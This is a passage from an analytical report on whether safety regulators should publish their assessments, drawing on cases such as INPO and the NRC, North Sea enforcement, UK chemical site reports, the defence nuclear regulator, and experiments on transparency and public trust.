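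The Bank of England has used this distinction to decide what to publish. Hansen and colleagues describe its interest rate committee as debating freely on the first day of a meeting and reading out prepared explanations on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years, but not of the first. Members have an incentive to prepare good arguments for the second day and can still raise half-formed ideas on the first.

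For a safety regulator, the equivalent would be to publish its reasons without the fishbowl transparency that Coglianese wanted to limit. An inspector could then tell a colleague "I don't trust this calculation" before knowing exactly what was wrong with it. Many useful doubts probably start that way, and an inspector who had to defend each one in public might raise it too late.

This works only if inspectors believe that their notes will stay private. The Federal Reserve's members believed that their meetings would stay private, and they were wrong. America's nuclear regulator also had to release much of its correspondence about Oconee. An inspector who remembers such cases may raise a doubt only in conversation, and the next inspector to work on the plant will not know about it. A regulator can reduce this risk by telling staff in advance what it will release and when, but it can't promise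 to withhold what the law requires it to disclose.

Keeping working papers private also makes it easier for a regulator to hide an inconvenient disagreement. The regulator could deal with this by requiring the final report to describe any serious objection that remains, without naming who raised it. Belgium's regulator did this with the ninth expert's objections, so readers could judge them on their technical merits and the expert did not have to become a public critic of the other eight.

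Nobody appears to have tested directly whether publication makes safety assessors write defensively. A regulator that keeps its internal advice could do so fairly cheaply by giving an independent engineer the specialists' original notes and the published report, and asking how many of the defects in the notes a reader of the report would recognise. Doing this for assessments from before and after the regulator began publishing could also show whether the notes themselves had become blander or shorter.

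## Do companies tell a publishing regulator less?

Inspectors get much of their information from licensees, and companies warn that they will tell a regulator less if it publishes its assessments.

Inspectors can walk round a plant, read its maintenance records and order tests, as Belgium's regulator did with the flaked steel. But they will usually hear about an engineer's suspicion that a test was too easy, or a manager's real reason for postponing a repair, only if somebody decides to tell them.

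Whether a published assessment reveals these things depends on what it includes. Suppose an engineer tells the regulator in a meeting that the seals on a cooling pump are wearing out faster than expected. The regulator could publish a requirement to test the seals before the plant restarts, or it could publish the minutes of the meeting. Outsiders would learn from either that the seals may be unreliable, but only the minutes would show who raised the problem. Some companies would fear publication of even the requirement, as American banks might fear published orders after depositors responded to them by withdrawing money.

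### The private evaluations after Three Mile Island

The American nuclear industry has made the best case for privacy. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, a presidential commission said that meeting the regulations was not enough and that the industry should "set and police its own standards of excellence". The companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. Its teams evaluate each plant against standards set above the legal minimum. They did so about every 17 months when GAO, Congress's auditors, published *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991).

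INPO can't fine a company or shut a plant. It relies on pressure from other companies, which have a selfish reason to apply it. Joseph Rees titled his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, after the idea that an accident at one company's plant would threaten them all.

INPO shares its evaluations with member companies and an industry-sponsored insurer, and lets inspectors from America's nuclear regulator, the NRC, read them, but does not publish them. Its officials told GAO that publication would make people less candid. They also thought it would lead companies to concentrate on meeting requirements instead of trying to exceed them, because INPO's reports list the ways a plant falls short of excellence, and a plant well above the legal minimum could look unsafe to the public. Licensees might likewise learn to promise less to a regulator that publishes findings against a standard higher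 than the law requires.

In 2010 INPO's leaders told the commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill that self-regulation had transformed nuclear safety, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. This is the industry's own account. Operators also gained experience over those years, and the NRC regulated them throughout, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from INPO, let alone from its confidentiality.

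### A lawsuit over candour

In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a consumer group, asked the NRC for another kind of INPO document, INPO's reports on significant events at particular plants. The NRC refused, and the group sued. The case took eight years, and the judges spent much of that time considering how publication would affect candour.

In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (U.S. District Court for D.C., 1990), INPO said its staff encourage people at the plant to speculate about why something went wrong, including by criticising themselves and their colleagues. Specialists from INPO and the NRC swore that people would be less open if the public could read the reports. INPO also said it would stop giving the reports to the NRC if the agency had to release them.

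The group had good replies. Companies already had to report events to the NRC, which published the reports. These often revealed human error, and the NRC conceded that they were truthful in what they covered. The group also argued that INPO's sources had more to fear from their employers than from the public, and the employers already received INPO's reports. If companies refused to cooperate, the NRC could use subpoenas and its power over their licences.

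The judge sided with the NRC anyway. He admitted that "neither more declarations nor a parade of witnesses" could settle beforehand whether people would be less candid. But he expected the NRC to have to force the companies to hand over the reports, which would mean lawsuits and delay, and he thought the NRC and INPO would become "wary allies" at best. He therefore based his decision on the expected damage to their relationship, without proof that plant staff would say less.

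In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a D.C. Circuit panel asked in 1991 for better evidence, including testimony from ordinary plant employees about whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk. That would have been very useful, but in 1992 the full court set aside the panel's ruling and decided the case without the testimony. Seven of the eleven judges ruled for the Commission, calling it "a matter of common sense" that people stop volunteering information when the government publishes it.

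The appeals court distinguished between information the government requires, which publication may make less reliable, and information companies volunteer, which they may stop supplying if it is published. This distinction is still useful, although the Supreme Court has since changed the legal test. An AI developer that chooses to show outsiders its safety case is volunteering information, so publication may lead it to stop. A reactor licensee must submit a safety case to operate, but it can write a less revealing one.

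Legal duties to report work best for events, because events leave traces. If a reactor shut down and the company failed to report it, somebody would probably notice. It would be much harder to prove that an engineer had a doubt and kept quiet. A regulator can put strong pressure on a company by withholding permission until it gets an answer, but it has to know what to ask.

The group also argued that if required information becomes public and volunteered information stays secret, an agency and an industry that both dislike publicity have a perverse incentive to keep reporting voluntary. It alleged that the NRC had planned to require much more reporting until INPO offered to run a voluntary system. The majority replied that disclosure law did not require agencies to collect information in whatever way would make most of it public.

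### A private channel beside a public one

INPO's history is a weak argument for relying on secrecy alone, because the NRC kept inspecting the same plants and publishing its own safety evaluations. GAO found no evidence that the NRC relied on INPO's evaluations instead of its own inspections. From August 1990, the NRC told its inspectors stationed at each plant to read INPO's evaluations, compare them with the NRC's findings, and check that the company had reported every significant safety problem. The inspectors could not take copies of the evaluations or base enforcement on them. A company could therefore be fairly frank with INPO without giving the NRC evidence for enforcement, and the NRC could still notice if INPO had found something its own inspectors had missed.

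It's unclear how much the NRC gained from this. In court, it said INPO's event reports gave it insight it could not get elsewhere. But its staff told GAO that INPO's plant evaluations were very general and that inspectors already knew about any significant problems in them. The staff could not name a time the NRC had used one in its oversight. Both statements may be true, since they concern different documents, but the plant evaluations seem to have helped the companies more than the regulator.

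The private channel also displaced some of the NRC's own work. In 1982 the agency cut one type of in-depth management inspection from ten plants a year to between three and six, because INPO was doing something similar. Over about two years, it also decided not to issue around 12 public safety notices because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One would have described relief valves with the wrong settings at three plants. The NRC issued about 90 notices a year, so the loss was small, but outsiders missed these warnings only because the agency wanted to avoid duplication. GAO recommended that the NRC issue such notices anyway.

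Public Citizen, the campaign group behind the lawsuit, later compared 56 INPO reports with the NRC's assessments of the same plants. Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections* reports the group's claim that the NRC had failed to address issues INPO raised in all eight areas INPO evaluated. Some difference is to be expected because INPO applied a higher standard. But outsiders can't tell whether a regulator acts on what it learns in confidence unless they see both the confidential reports and the regulator's own assessments, as Public Citizen did.

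Officials who wanted an offshore drilling body modeled on INPO also wanted to keep a public regulator. The spill commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, told Reuters that such a body could work if the government backed it very strongly (Insurance Journal, *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety*, 2010). The commission's report called it "a supplement to government oversight" (quoted in Oil & Gas Journal, *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*).

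### British officials and freedom of information

Civil servants have made similar predictions about themselves. When Britain's Freedom of Information Act came into force in 2005, critics warned that officials would give blander advice and write less of it down. Hazell, Worthy and Glover (2010) evaluated how the Act had worked in Whitehall in *The impact of the Freedom of Information Act on central government*, and found "very little evidence" of a significant chilling effect, according to the BBC (2010). The Constitution Unit, the University College London research centre where they worked, says in *Evaluating Freedom of Information* that their findings challenged the myth of a chilling effect.

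The government was less sure and appointed an Independent Commission on Freedom of Information. In 2016 the commission concluded that the Act was generally working well but recommended stronger protection for internal policy discussions.

A chilling effect is hard to detect because a frank note that nobody wrote leaves no trace. Researchers have to ask people about it, and the answers are unreliable. An official who has stopped keeping proper records may not want to admit it, while one who dislikes the Act has a reason to exaggerate the harm. Records can also get thinner for other reasons, such as people settling more things by phone. Finding very little evidence of a chilling effect is therefore only moderately reassuring.

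The British research is even less reassuring about companies. Advising ministers is part of an official's job, and the Act lets departments withhold much of that advice when disclosure would do more harm than good. A company has no similar duty to share its private doubts with a regulator, and it must consider its shareholders and competitors. The research still suggests that people who predict they will stop being frank may be overestimating the effect, particularly if the law protects their internal discussions.

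### Naming companies in the North Sea

A recent British dispute is about when a regulator should name the companies it investigates. The North Sea Transition Authority (NSTA) licenses oil and gas production and makes companies plug their old wells, while HSE regulates offshore safety. The NSTA used to name companies only after finishing an investigation and taking formal action. In August 2024 it consulted on naming them as soon as it opened one.

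According to the law firm HSF Kramer's summary of the responses, companies warned that early publicity would make them more defensive and less cooperative with the NSTA. They also said it would be unfair, because the NSTA can open an investigation on fairly slight grounds and then take years to finish it. Respondents broadly agreed that the regulator should be transparent, but pointed out that HSE publishes enforcement details only after making a final decision.

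The NSTA confirmed the policy in July 2025, largely as proposed. It normally intends to name a company when it opens an investigation, and again if it warns the company of a possible penalty. It also intends to publish how many inactive wells each company has and its progress in dealing with them. It will normally invite the company's comments first, and it can make exceptions. One reason it lists against publishing is that companies may stop reporting their own risks, and one reason in favour is that publicity may prompt third parties to come forward with information. The NSTA therefore accepted that the companies might be right but did not think this justified secrecy in general.

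The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates Britain's financial firms, considered a similar plan and dropped it in March 2025. It worried that publicity would discourage firms from settling early and pressure it to pursue cases it would otherwise abandon. Like the oil companies' warnings, these were predictions about a policy that nobody had tried.

Events since then do not settle the question. Beckman's *NSTA fines EnQuest for non-compliance with North Sea P&A obligations* reports that the NSTA fined EnQuest £16.5 million for failing to decommission 33 wells. The NSTA also fined two other operators, CNR and NEO, a total of £350,000. Offshore Engineer's *NSTA Fines Two North Sea Operators for Emissions, Decom Breaches* reports the NSTA's statement that both cooperated fully with its investigations. But their breaches took place in 2023 and early 2024, before the NSTA proposed the policy.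 A company that cooperates once it is under investigation may also be less willing to report the next problem itself.

The CNR case does show that a regulator can sometimes find a breach that a company hasn't reported. CNR first exceeded its annual limit for venting gas in March 2023 but didn't realise until November, when the NSTA pointed it out, so the company had not been hiding the breach.

### Findings and conversations

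A regulator can publish its findings without publishing what the company told it during the process. Norway's offshore regulators value trust with companies, yet they publish their audit results. According to *Offshore*, in May 2026 Norway's offshore safety regulator listed five breaches at Equinor's onshore control room for the Valemon gas field, including poor monitoring of alarms and a firewater system that responded too slowly. It asked the company to explain by 19 June how it would fix them. Norway's system evidently still works with this publicity, but outsiders don't know what Equinor might have told a regulator that published less.

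The better evidence that people say less is about conversations. Federal Reserve officials asked each other fewer questions once they knew the public would read the transcripts, and the sworn statements about INPO concerned people speculating aloud about their own mistakes. Companies that object to published findings mostly offer predictions. In the North Sea, companies objected instead to being named before the regulator had found anything.

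It can be hard for a regulator to publish its findings without revealing what a company told it. In its published account of the EnQuest case, the NSTA said that the company had deliberately put off the cost of plugging its wells, and that it had repeatedly asked for more time and then missed the new deadlines. Other companies may now put less in their requests for extensions. But the NSTA would have found it harder to justify the fine without mentioning EnQuest's requests, because they helped to show that the delay was deliberate.

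A safety regulator usually has an easier choice, because an assessment can describe a defect, the evidence for it and the required repair without revealing who admitted what. It could also note when the company raised the problem itself, without naming the engineer, which would give the company some public credit for candour.

Regulators could measure part of the effect by comparing what companies report with what inspectors find on their own. Suppose that in the year before a regulator starts publishing, its inspectors find 40 breaches, 30 of which the companies had already reported. The following year the inspectors find 60, and again the companies had reported 30. The number reported is the same, but the share has fallen from 75% to 50%, which would suggest that the companies had become less open. For the comparison to be fair, the inspectors would have to search equally hard in both years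 and not use the companies' reports as a guide.

This would work for breaches, which inspectors can find, but not for doubts that people at the company keep to themselves. To learn about those, a regulator would have to ask the plant's own staff what they leave out, as the American appeal panel wanted in 1991.

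## Who reads published assessments, and what do they cost?

The few counts that exist suggest that not many people read published regulatory documents, although companies that fear publication and campaigners who demand it both assume that somebody will. Most of these counts cover documents that companies wrote, such as reactor designs and clinical trial reports. No comparable count seems to exist for a regulator's own safety assessments.

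### Comments, visits and downloads

Britain's regulators can assess a new reactor design before anyone applies to build it on a particular site. The Environment Agency's *New nuclear power stations* (2023) requires the company behind the design to put information about it on a website, invite comments and answer them. The regulators see these exchanges and can use them in their work. *Comments process on UK HPR1000 nuclear technology ends*, a press release from Bradwell B, the project that planned to use that reactor, reports over 70 responses between November 2017 and the end of the process nearly four years later, or about one every three weeks. It describes this as similar to the response in earlier design assessments.

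The Environment Agency also consulted the public on its preliminary conclusions and assessment reports for 12 weeks, ending on 4 April 2021 (Bradwell B's *Environment Agency’s public consultation on reactor design closes*). Critics could read its reasoning before it made its final decision. In their final decision documents, the regulators answered the points people had raised (Environment Agency's *Generic design assessment of the UK HPR1000 reactor*).

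The United States has counted the people who went in person to read companies' chemical accident analyses. American companies that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals must give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) an analysis of what a serious accident could do outside the site. Under a rule from 2000, the government set up 55 reading rooms where anyone can see these analyses on paper. Visitors usually have to book, and must show photo identification and sign a statement that they have not read analyses for more than ten sites that month. They may not photocopy anything.

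EPA's *Distribution of Offsite Consequence Analysis Information* records 36 reading-room visits from 2022 to 2024. An earlier filing, EPA's *Statement Supporting the Renewal of Information Collection*, records 76 visits from 2016 to 2018, down from 227 in the previous period. State and local agencies can offer similar access, but none of those the EPA contacted had recorded a visit. The EPA invited comments on its plans to renew the reading-room paperwork in 2022 and 2025, and received none.

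Some readers may have moved online. The EPA expects a website called Right to Know to make most in-person visits unnecessary. But the agency's own online tool for checking whether an address is in a plant's danger zone received only 349 inquiries in 2019 and 295 in 2020.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has attracted far more people. In October 2016 it began publishing the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a medicine. In the first year, 3,641 users viewed documents 22,164 times and downloaded them 80,537 times.

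| What people could read | Period | Recorded use | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company documents on the UK HPR1000 | November 2017 to autumn 2021 | Over 70 comments | Bradwell B |
| Accident analyses in US reading rooms | 2016 to 2018 | 76 visits | EPA |
| Accident analyses in US reading rooms | 2022 to 2024 | 36 visits | EPA |
| Clinical reports on 50 medicines | October 2016 to October 2017 | 3,641 users, 80,537 downloads | EMA |

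Writing a comment takes more effort than downloading a file, so the figures are not directly comparable. The reading rooms are also difficult to access, while EMA's readers need only an internet connection and an account.

### Who the readers are

None of these counts cleanly separates the general public from specialists, journalists and campaigners. Bradwell B attributes the reactor comments to "members of the public and organisations with an interest", and says they covered waste, climate change and how the company managed the design. General Nuclear System, the company behind the design, notes in *Common comment themes* that a number of comments were outside the scope of the assessment because they concerned national nuclear policy or particular sites. Probably well under 70 comments therefore tested the safety argument.

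From 2022 to 2024, 114 people or organisations registered to receive the American chemical data electronically, about three times the number of reading-room visits. The EPA says only some of the registrants were state and local agencies, which use the data for such things as emergency planning.

EMA's download figure covers non-commercial research, and general users are counted separately. But downloads are a poor measure of reading. Quigley reports in *EMA Clinical Data Publication (CDP)* that the first year's output was 3,279 documents with about 1.3 million pages. If 25 researchers each downloaded everything, they would account for the entire download figure, and it is unlikely that any of them would have read it all.

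Journalists and campaigners are hard to identify in any of these figures, although a single article can reach more people than the assessment itself. They are also likely to use the assessment differently from specialists, who may tell the regulator that a calculation is wrong. A journalist is more likely to report that the regulator has an unresolved concern.

### When one reader is enough

Publishing an assessment can improve scrutiny even if few people read it, because one competent reader may be enough, as the hydrogen dispute in Belgium showed. If 70 members of the public read an assessment, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing and reporting a particular mistake, the chance that at least one does so is about 7%. If five specialists read it instead, and each has a 9% chance, the chance that at least one does so rises to about 38%. These numbers are invented, but the example suggests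 that a regulator would gain more by sending its assessment to a few specialists than by advertising it widely.

The argument for publication fails if nobody competent reads the assessments. In a narrow field, most people who understand a design may work for the company, its suppliers or the regulator. The argument also fails if competent readers can't use the document. A chemical engineer in an American reading room can't take a copy away to check a calculation, and anyone who wants to compare plants can normally see information on only ten a month. Redaction can also prevent the check if it removes a figure the engineer needs.

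Publication may also have less effect on inspectors after years without a serious comment, because they could reasonably conclude that no outside expert reads their work. Regulators could counter this by paying a specialist to review a few published assessments each year, without telling inspectors in advance which ones.

### What Britain's nuclear taskforce blamed

Publishing assessments would be hard to justify if it were a major reason why nuclear projects are slow and expensive. In 2025 the British government asked the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by John Fingleton, to examine nuclear regulation. The taskforce received over 100 responses to its call for evidence. Its interim report in August said the most prominent complaint was that the system was "unnecessarily slow, inefficient, and costly", but also listed the regulators' transparency as one of their main strengths (Nuclear Regulatory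 Taskforce, 2025).

In the final report that November, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, Fingleton (2025) called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. He identified five main regulatory problems: too many regulators with no clear leader, decisions out of proportion to the risk, laws that put process before results, an indecisive government, and an industry with weak incentives to control costs. Publication is not among them, and he recommended a new commission that would make the final decision on major nuclear questions after hearing the arguments in public, except where national security prevented it. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the government is taking forward all the recommendations and expects to finish by the end of 2027.

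Companies told the taskforce that they rarely challenge the regulator, partly because doing so might damage their reputation for safety with the regulator or the public. Publishing assessments may make them even less willing to dispute an unnecessary requirement, because everyone could read the regulator's side of the argument.

The taskforce also worried that standards keep rising as the best recent practice becomes guidance for the next project. Published assessments could add to this, because a licensee can see what satisfied inspectors last time and offer at least as much. But they could also help a licensee resist a higher standard, if it can point to a case in which the regulator accepted less.

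The taskforce was not completely open about its own evidence. Fingleton did not cite individual responses in the main text, partly so that people would speak freely.

### What publishing costs

An inspector has to write an assessment whether or not the regulator publishes it, so publishing mainly adds the work of making it readable to outsiders and removing sensitive passages. There seem to be no figures for how long this takes at a safety regulator. Licensees in Britain may pay for much of this work, because ONR recovers about 95% of its costs from the companies it regulates.

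EMA's experience suggests that publishing the company's evidence too can take considerable work. Companies had to anonymise the reports before publication, and the agency had to review each passage they wanted to remove as commercially confidential. It rejected 76% of these requests, according to Pink Sheet's *EMA's Clinical Data Policy One Year On*. EMA later suspended publication for everything except COVID-19 medicines, then resumed it in stages, starting with new medicines its experts assessed from September 2023 (EMA's *Clinical data publication*). The suspension was in line with the agency's work programme, which suggests that publication competed with its other work.

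Restricting access also takes time. For planning purposes, the EPA assumed that state and local reading rooms would serve five people a year, although it had found no visitors. It estimated that staff would spend 15 hours a year serving them and 60 hours learning to handle the documents securely.

Publication delays a decision only if the regulator waits for comments. The UK HPR1000's promoters collected comments during the assessment, so this probably added little time. The Environment Agency's consultation lasted 12 weeks in a process that can take up to four years, and the regulators could work on other parts of the design during it. Waiting 12 weeks would matter much more for a reactor that had shut down and needed permission to restart.

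Commercial harm is harder to measure. In its first year of publication, EMA allowed companies to remove commercially confidential material from only 0.01% of pages, or about 130 out of 1.3 million, and all the companies complied with the policy. This shows that a regulator can publish a great deal with few redactions, but not whether the published pages helped competitors. Publishing bad news about a company can do more damage than revealing its methods, as American banks found.

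Published reasons can also help opponents take a regulator to court. According to Fingleton, the Environment Agency's decisions are far more open to outside challenge than ONR's, and courts review the agency's decisions more often. Both regulators publish the reasons for their decisions on reactor designs, so the difference probably has more to do with environmental law and the agency's wider work than with publication. There seems to be no count of how many of these cases relied on a published assessment.

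Withholding documents leads to lawsuits too, as it did with INPO's reports and the Boeing 737 MAX.

### Chemical plant reports after September 2001

Security is a stronger reason than cost for withholding a document, but it is easy to apply too broadly. Britain's most hazardous chemical sites must give regulators a detailed safety report. In 1995 a minister told Parliament that the law did not allow the Health and Safety Executive to make these reports generally available (Hansard, 1995). Regulations introduced in 1999 required regulators to place the reports on public registers.

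On 28 November 2001, weeks after the terrorist attacks on the United States, the government ordered regulators to keep all the reports off the registers. In Hansard (2001), the minister responsible, Stephen Byers, described this as a temporary measure that would allow time to remove sensitive information. The order applied to 430 sites, though only a small number of their reports were on the registers at the time.

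The ban was still in force about 12 years later, when *Developing options for providing COMAH site information to the public* (Durling, Gaskarth and colleagues) reported officials' accounts of it. Officials said that deciding what to withhold at each site had been "almost intractable", and that the ban had let the government, regulators and companies avoid those decisions. Some companies had not identified their commercial secrets because they knew that nobody outside would see the reports. The European Commission eventually forced the issue by making clear that it would not accept a blanket ban after a new directive took effect in June 2015.

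Durling and colleagues show how a regulator can remove dangerous information and still publish something useful. They drew a map of the areas that an accident at a fictional chemical company could affect. The curve of the boundary revealed that a major accident could start at two places on the site, which would help a terrorist choose a target. They then redrew the boundary to follow nearby streets and the river, which hid the two places and made the map easier for residents to understand.

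They also wrote summaries of six to eight pages for nine real sites. In doing so, they noticed that few of the safety reports highlighted basic precautions such as keeping buildings far enough apart to stop a fire spreading. Writing for the public therefore exposed a weakness in how companies explained their safety measures, though not necessarily in the measures themselves. In October 2013 officials decided that the summaries contained too little to replace the reports, so anyone who asked for a safety report would have to receive the full version, with sensitive passages removed.

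Inspectors kept assessing the reports during the ban, and companies still had to tell people living nearby what to do in an accident. However, outside engineers could no longer check the companies' arguments. Nobody can say how much this affected safety, because so few reports had been public before the ban. People can now ask HSE for more information about a site's inspections, according to HSE's *Public information on establishments subject to COMAH 2015*. But The Chemical Engineer's *UK safety regulator responds in full to fewer than a quarter* ranks HSE second from last among 39 government bodies for answering information requests in full.

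### The defence regulator's annual reports

The Ministry of Defence is a better comparison because it published its nuclear safety regulator's reports for years and then stopped. The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator oversees Britain's nuclear submarines and weapons. It is part of the ministry and has no legal powers of its own. Its annual reports cover the whole programme, so they are less detailed than an assessment of a single safety case.

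After a freedom of information challenge in 2010, the ministry released ten of these reports. The Ferret, a Scottish investigative news site, found that those for 2005 to 2015 raised "regulatory risks" 86 times, including 13 that the regulator considered high priority (*‘Devastating’ nuclear accident risks kept under wraps*). One recurring problem was a growing shortage of nuclear engineers.

In 2017 the ministry stopped publishing the reports. Peter Burt, a researcher and campaigner, requested the one for 2015–16. The ministry argued that disclosure would make the regulator less candid and endanger national security. In ICO's *Decision notice* (2018), the Information Commissioner rejected the candour argument because the regulator did not seem to have become less frank after the earlier reports came out. But she accepted that the ministry could withhold parts of the report on security grounds.

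An information tribunal also accepted the security argument. The judge admitted he had heard no evidence of a hostile state using the earlier reports, but he thought adversaries could combine small pieces of information from different sources, which he called a "mosaic effect". He also thought later reports would reveal new information about the planned Dreadnought submarines.

This argument is hard to limit, because almost any fact might help somebody when combined with others. It is much more persuasive for a weakness in a submarine's reactor than for a shortage of staff. The ministry also applied it to the regulator's overall verdict. According to The Ferret's *MoD keeps Trident's official safety assessments secret*, a defence minister refused to tell Parliament even how the regulator had rated nuclear safety in the previous three years. The Ferret later reported that the ministry would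 not explain its continued secrecy because doing so might damage relations with the Scottish government, which is a political reason rather than a security one.

The Ministry of Defence says that ministers still receive independent assessments and hold the people responsible to account. The Defence Safety Authority, which includes the nuclear regulator, still releases an annual report, but The Ferret's *Revealed* found that the ministry had classified the nuclear section as secret. ONR, which still regulates some defence sites, including Devonport, privately told the ministry that it disagreed with the decision to stop publishing.

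Most of the remaining scrutiny therefore comes from within government, and outsiders have little way of knowing whether it works. In 2019, after an appeal, the ministry released an extract from the 2015–16 report showing that the regulator had too few staff to complete all its "essential tasks" (The Ferret's *Nuclear bomb programme struggled with staff shortages, says MoD report*). In 2025 the taskforce found that only 28 of the regulator's 34 posts were filled and described it as under-resourced.

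This does not show that secrecy caused the regulator's staffing shortage. The wider shortage of engineers across the defence programme had persisted through the years when the reports were public, so publication had not solved that problem. But it did let Parliament and the press know about the wider shortage at the time, whereas they learned about the regulator's own shortage years late.

Fingleton's final report recommends merging the defence regulator into ONR, which routinely publishes its assessments and can take legal action. The government would still have to decide how much to publish about submarines and warheads.

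## Does publication raise public trust?

Regulators also publish their work because they expect openness to make the public trust them. In ONR's draft *Policy for openness and transparency with interested stakeholders and the public* (2022), the chief executive at the time, Mark Foy, wrote of the public, "Our success will always depend on their confidence in us." The European Medicines Agency also expects its openness to build trust, according to Löfstedt, Way and colleagues (2016) in *Transparency of medicines data and safety issues*. People working on nuclear waste have similar hopes for the safety case itself. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Building Confidence in the Face of Uncertainty* (2023) describes a workshop in Bern on explaining safety evidence to non-technical audiences to increase their confidence in it.

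Public trust would improve scrutiny only if publication raised trust and a trusted regulator then examined safety cases more thoroughly or acted on them more readily. Researchers have tested the first condition much more than the second.

### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguished trust from trustworthiness in *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures. Trust is the public's attitude to a regulator, while trustworthiness is whether the regulator deserves to be trusted.

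Greater public trust is useful only if the regulator deserves it. Many observers' confidence in American offshore regulation did not make the Deepwater Horizon rig safer. It may even have done harm, because people who think a regulator is doing well have little reason to check its work.

Publication can help even when it lowers trust. Suppose the public knows so little about two regulators, one thorough and one careless, that it rates both 3.2 out of 5 for trust. After both publish their assessments, the thorough one rises to 3.4 and the careless one falls to 2.2. In this invented example, average trust falls from 3.2 to 2.8, but people have a better idea of which regulator to rely on. A survey that reported only the average would make publication look like a mistake.

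People can also trust an institution without knowing much about it. *Mapping trust relationships in organ donation and transplantation* cites a representative Spanish survey in which most people trusted the transplant system and considered it transparent. But most did not know that Spain treats people as donors unless they opt out, so their trust probably did not come from reading the rules.

### Dutch and Korean students

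Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues (2013), in *A Cross-National Comparative Experiment on the Effect of Transparency on Trust*, ran three experiments with 381 students in the Netherlands and three with 279 students in South Korea. The Dutch experiments were about how a municipality dealt with air pollution, and the Korean ones about how central government tried to prevent identity theft. Some students read a website about the policy, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated the government body from 1 to 5 for competence, benevolence and honesty.

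In one experiment, the website fully explained how officials had reached their decision. In another, it described the policy's good and bad sides. In the last, some students read that the policy had good results and others read that it had bad ones.

| What students read | Competence, Netherlands (control group → readers) | Competence, South Korea (control group → readers) |
|---|---|---|
| Full account of the decision | 3.38 → 3.28 | 2.66 → 1.73 |
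| Good and bad sides of the policy | 3.22 → 3.02 | 2.37 → 1.97 |
| Good results | 3.15 → 3.23 | 2.93 → 3.23 |
| Bad results | 3.15 → 3.07 | 2.93 → 1.87 |

Only the three falls in South Korea were statistically significant. The Dutch students rated competence slightly lower after reading about bad results than after reading about good ones, but neither group differed clearly from the control group. Openness did not significantly change ratings of honesty or benevolence in either country. This surprised Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues, since people might be expected to see a government as more honest when it explains its decisions.

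The full account of a decision is the closest of these to a published safety assessment, and it lowered the Korean ratings by almost a whole point. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues suggest that people in a more hierarchical society may expect their government to know everything, and are disappointed to see that it doesn't. Their other explanation is that the Dutch are more used to open government and critical news coverage. The experiments cannot separate these explanations, particularly because students in the two countries read about different problems and levels of government.

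The published comparisons are also small, covering 229 Dutch and 151 Korean students, with only 14 people in one Korean group. Because the control groups read nothing, the experiments can't separate the effect of openness from the effect of thinking about the subject. A Korean student might have rated the government lower because the website reminded them how common identity theft is. And if the government was handling the problem badly, the students who lost confidence in it had formed a more accurate view.

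Other studies have had mixed results. Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2016), in *Transparency and Trust in Government*, report that earlier experiments and surveys found positive effects in some cases and harmful ones in others. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) concluded, as their title puts it, that *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*. That is encouraging for a regulator that wants to admit uncertainty, although people can trust a piece of evidence without trusting the institution that presents it.

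### People who never read the assessment

Researchers sent the students to a website, but few members of the public will read a safety assessment unprompted. Publication might still reassure people who never open the document, because they know they can read it.

In *Latent transparency and trust in government*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin used two survey experiments to test whether awareness of freedom of information rights increases trust in government agencies. They expected that it would, but awareness tended to make no difference or to go with slightly lower trust. Being reminded of a right to information may make people wonder what officials would otherwise hide.

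A regulator that publishes a careful assessment may gain or lose trust depending on how a local newspaper reports it, because most people who hear about the assessment will hear about it from somebody else. That description could matter more than the regulator's procedure. In a study of health care decisions included in DemocracySpot's research round-up, *Does transparency lead to trust?* (2013), the form of decision-making had no significant effect on whether people considered it legitimate, but a positive or negative description of the procedure changed their view of both the procedure and its outcome.

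Earlier research had found that most Europeans had not heard of the bodies that regulate their medicines, so *Effects of Public Trust on Behavioural Intentions in the Pharmaceutical Sector* (Balog-Way, Evensen and colleagues, 2019) did not ask people how far they trusted the European Medicines Agency. The survey instead asked 6,001 adults in six countries about other sources of advice. People trusted doctors, pharmacists and hospitals much more than the internet or the mass media, and trusted drug companies particularly little. If the same is true of nuclear safety, a regulator might do more for public confidence by explaining its assessment to people residents already trust than by putting it on a website.

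### Showing patients the raw data

The medicines research also shows that safety information can alarm people when nobody explains it to them. Löfstedt and Way (2016), in *Transparency and trust in the European pharmaceutical sector*, interviewed 200 people face to face in Britain and the Netherlands and showed them raw data from a periodic safety update report, a regular report on a medicine's safety. Regulators were proposing to release this kind of data. People were shocked and became more worried, and many said they would reconsider taking their medicines and seek further advice.

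Löfstedt and Way call this fishbowl transparency, by which they mean full disclosure without explanation, a slightly different sense from Coglianese's. Their result is a reason not to release a licensee's raw data by itself, but it is less relevant to a safety assessment, which explains what the data mean and why the inspector was satisfied. The campaigners who relied on Doel 3's published inspection figures had a similar difficulty.

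Patients can also worry about a medicine without distrusting its regulator, and might even be grateful to the regulator for releasing the data that frightened them. The worry is useful if it leads them to ask a doctor, but it could be dangerous if they stop taking a medicine they need.

Bouder, Way and colleagues (2015), in *Transparency in Europe*, surveyed 5,648 people in Britain, the Netherlands, Spain, France, Germany and Sweden about regulators' new openness policies. They found clear differences between countries in how people were likely to react, and recommended that regulators explain benefits and risks when they release data.

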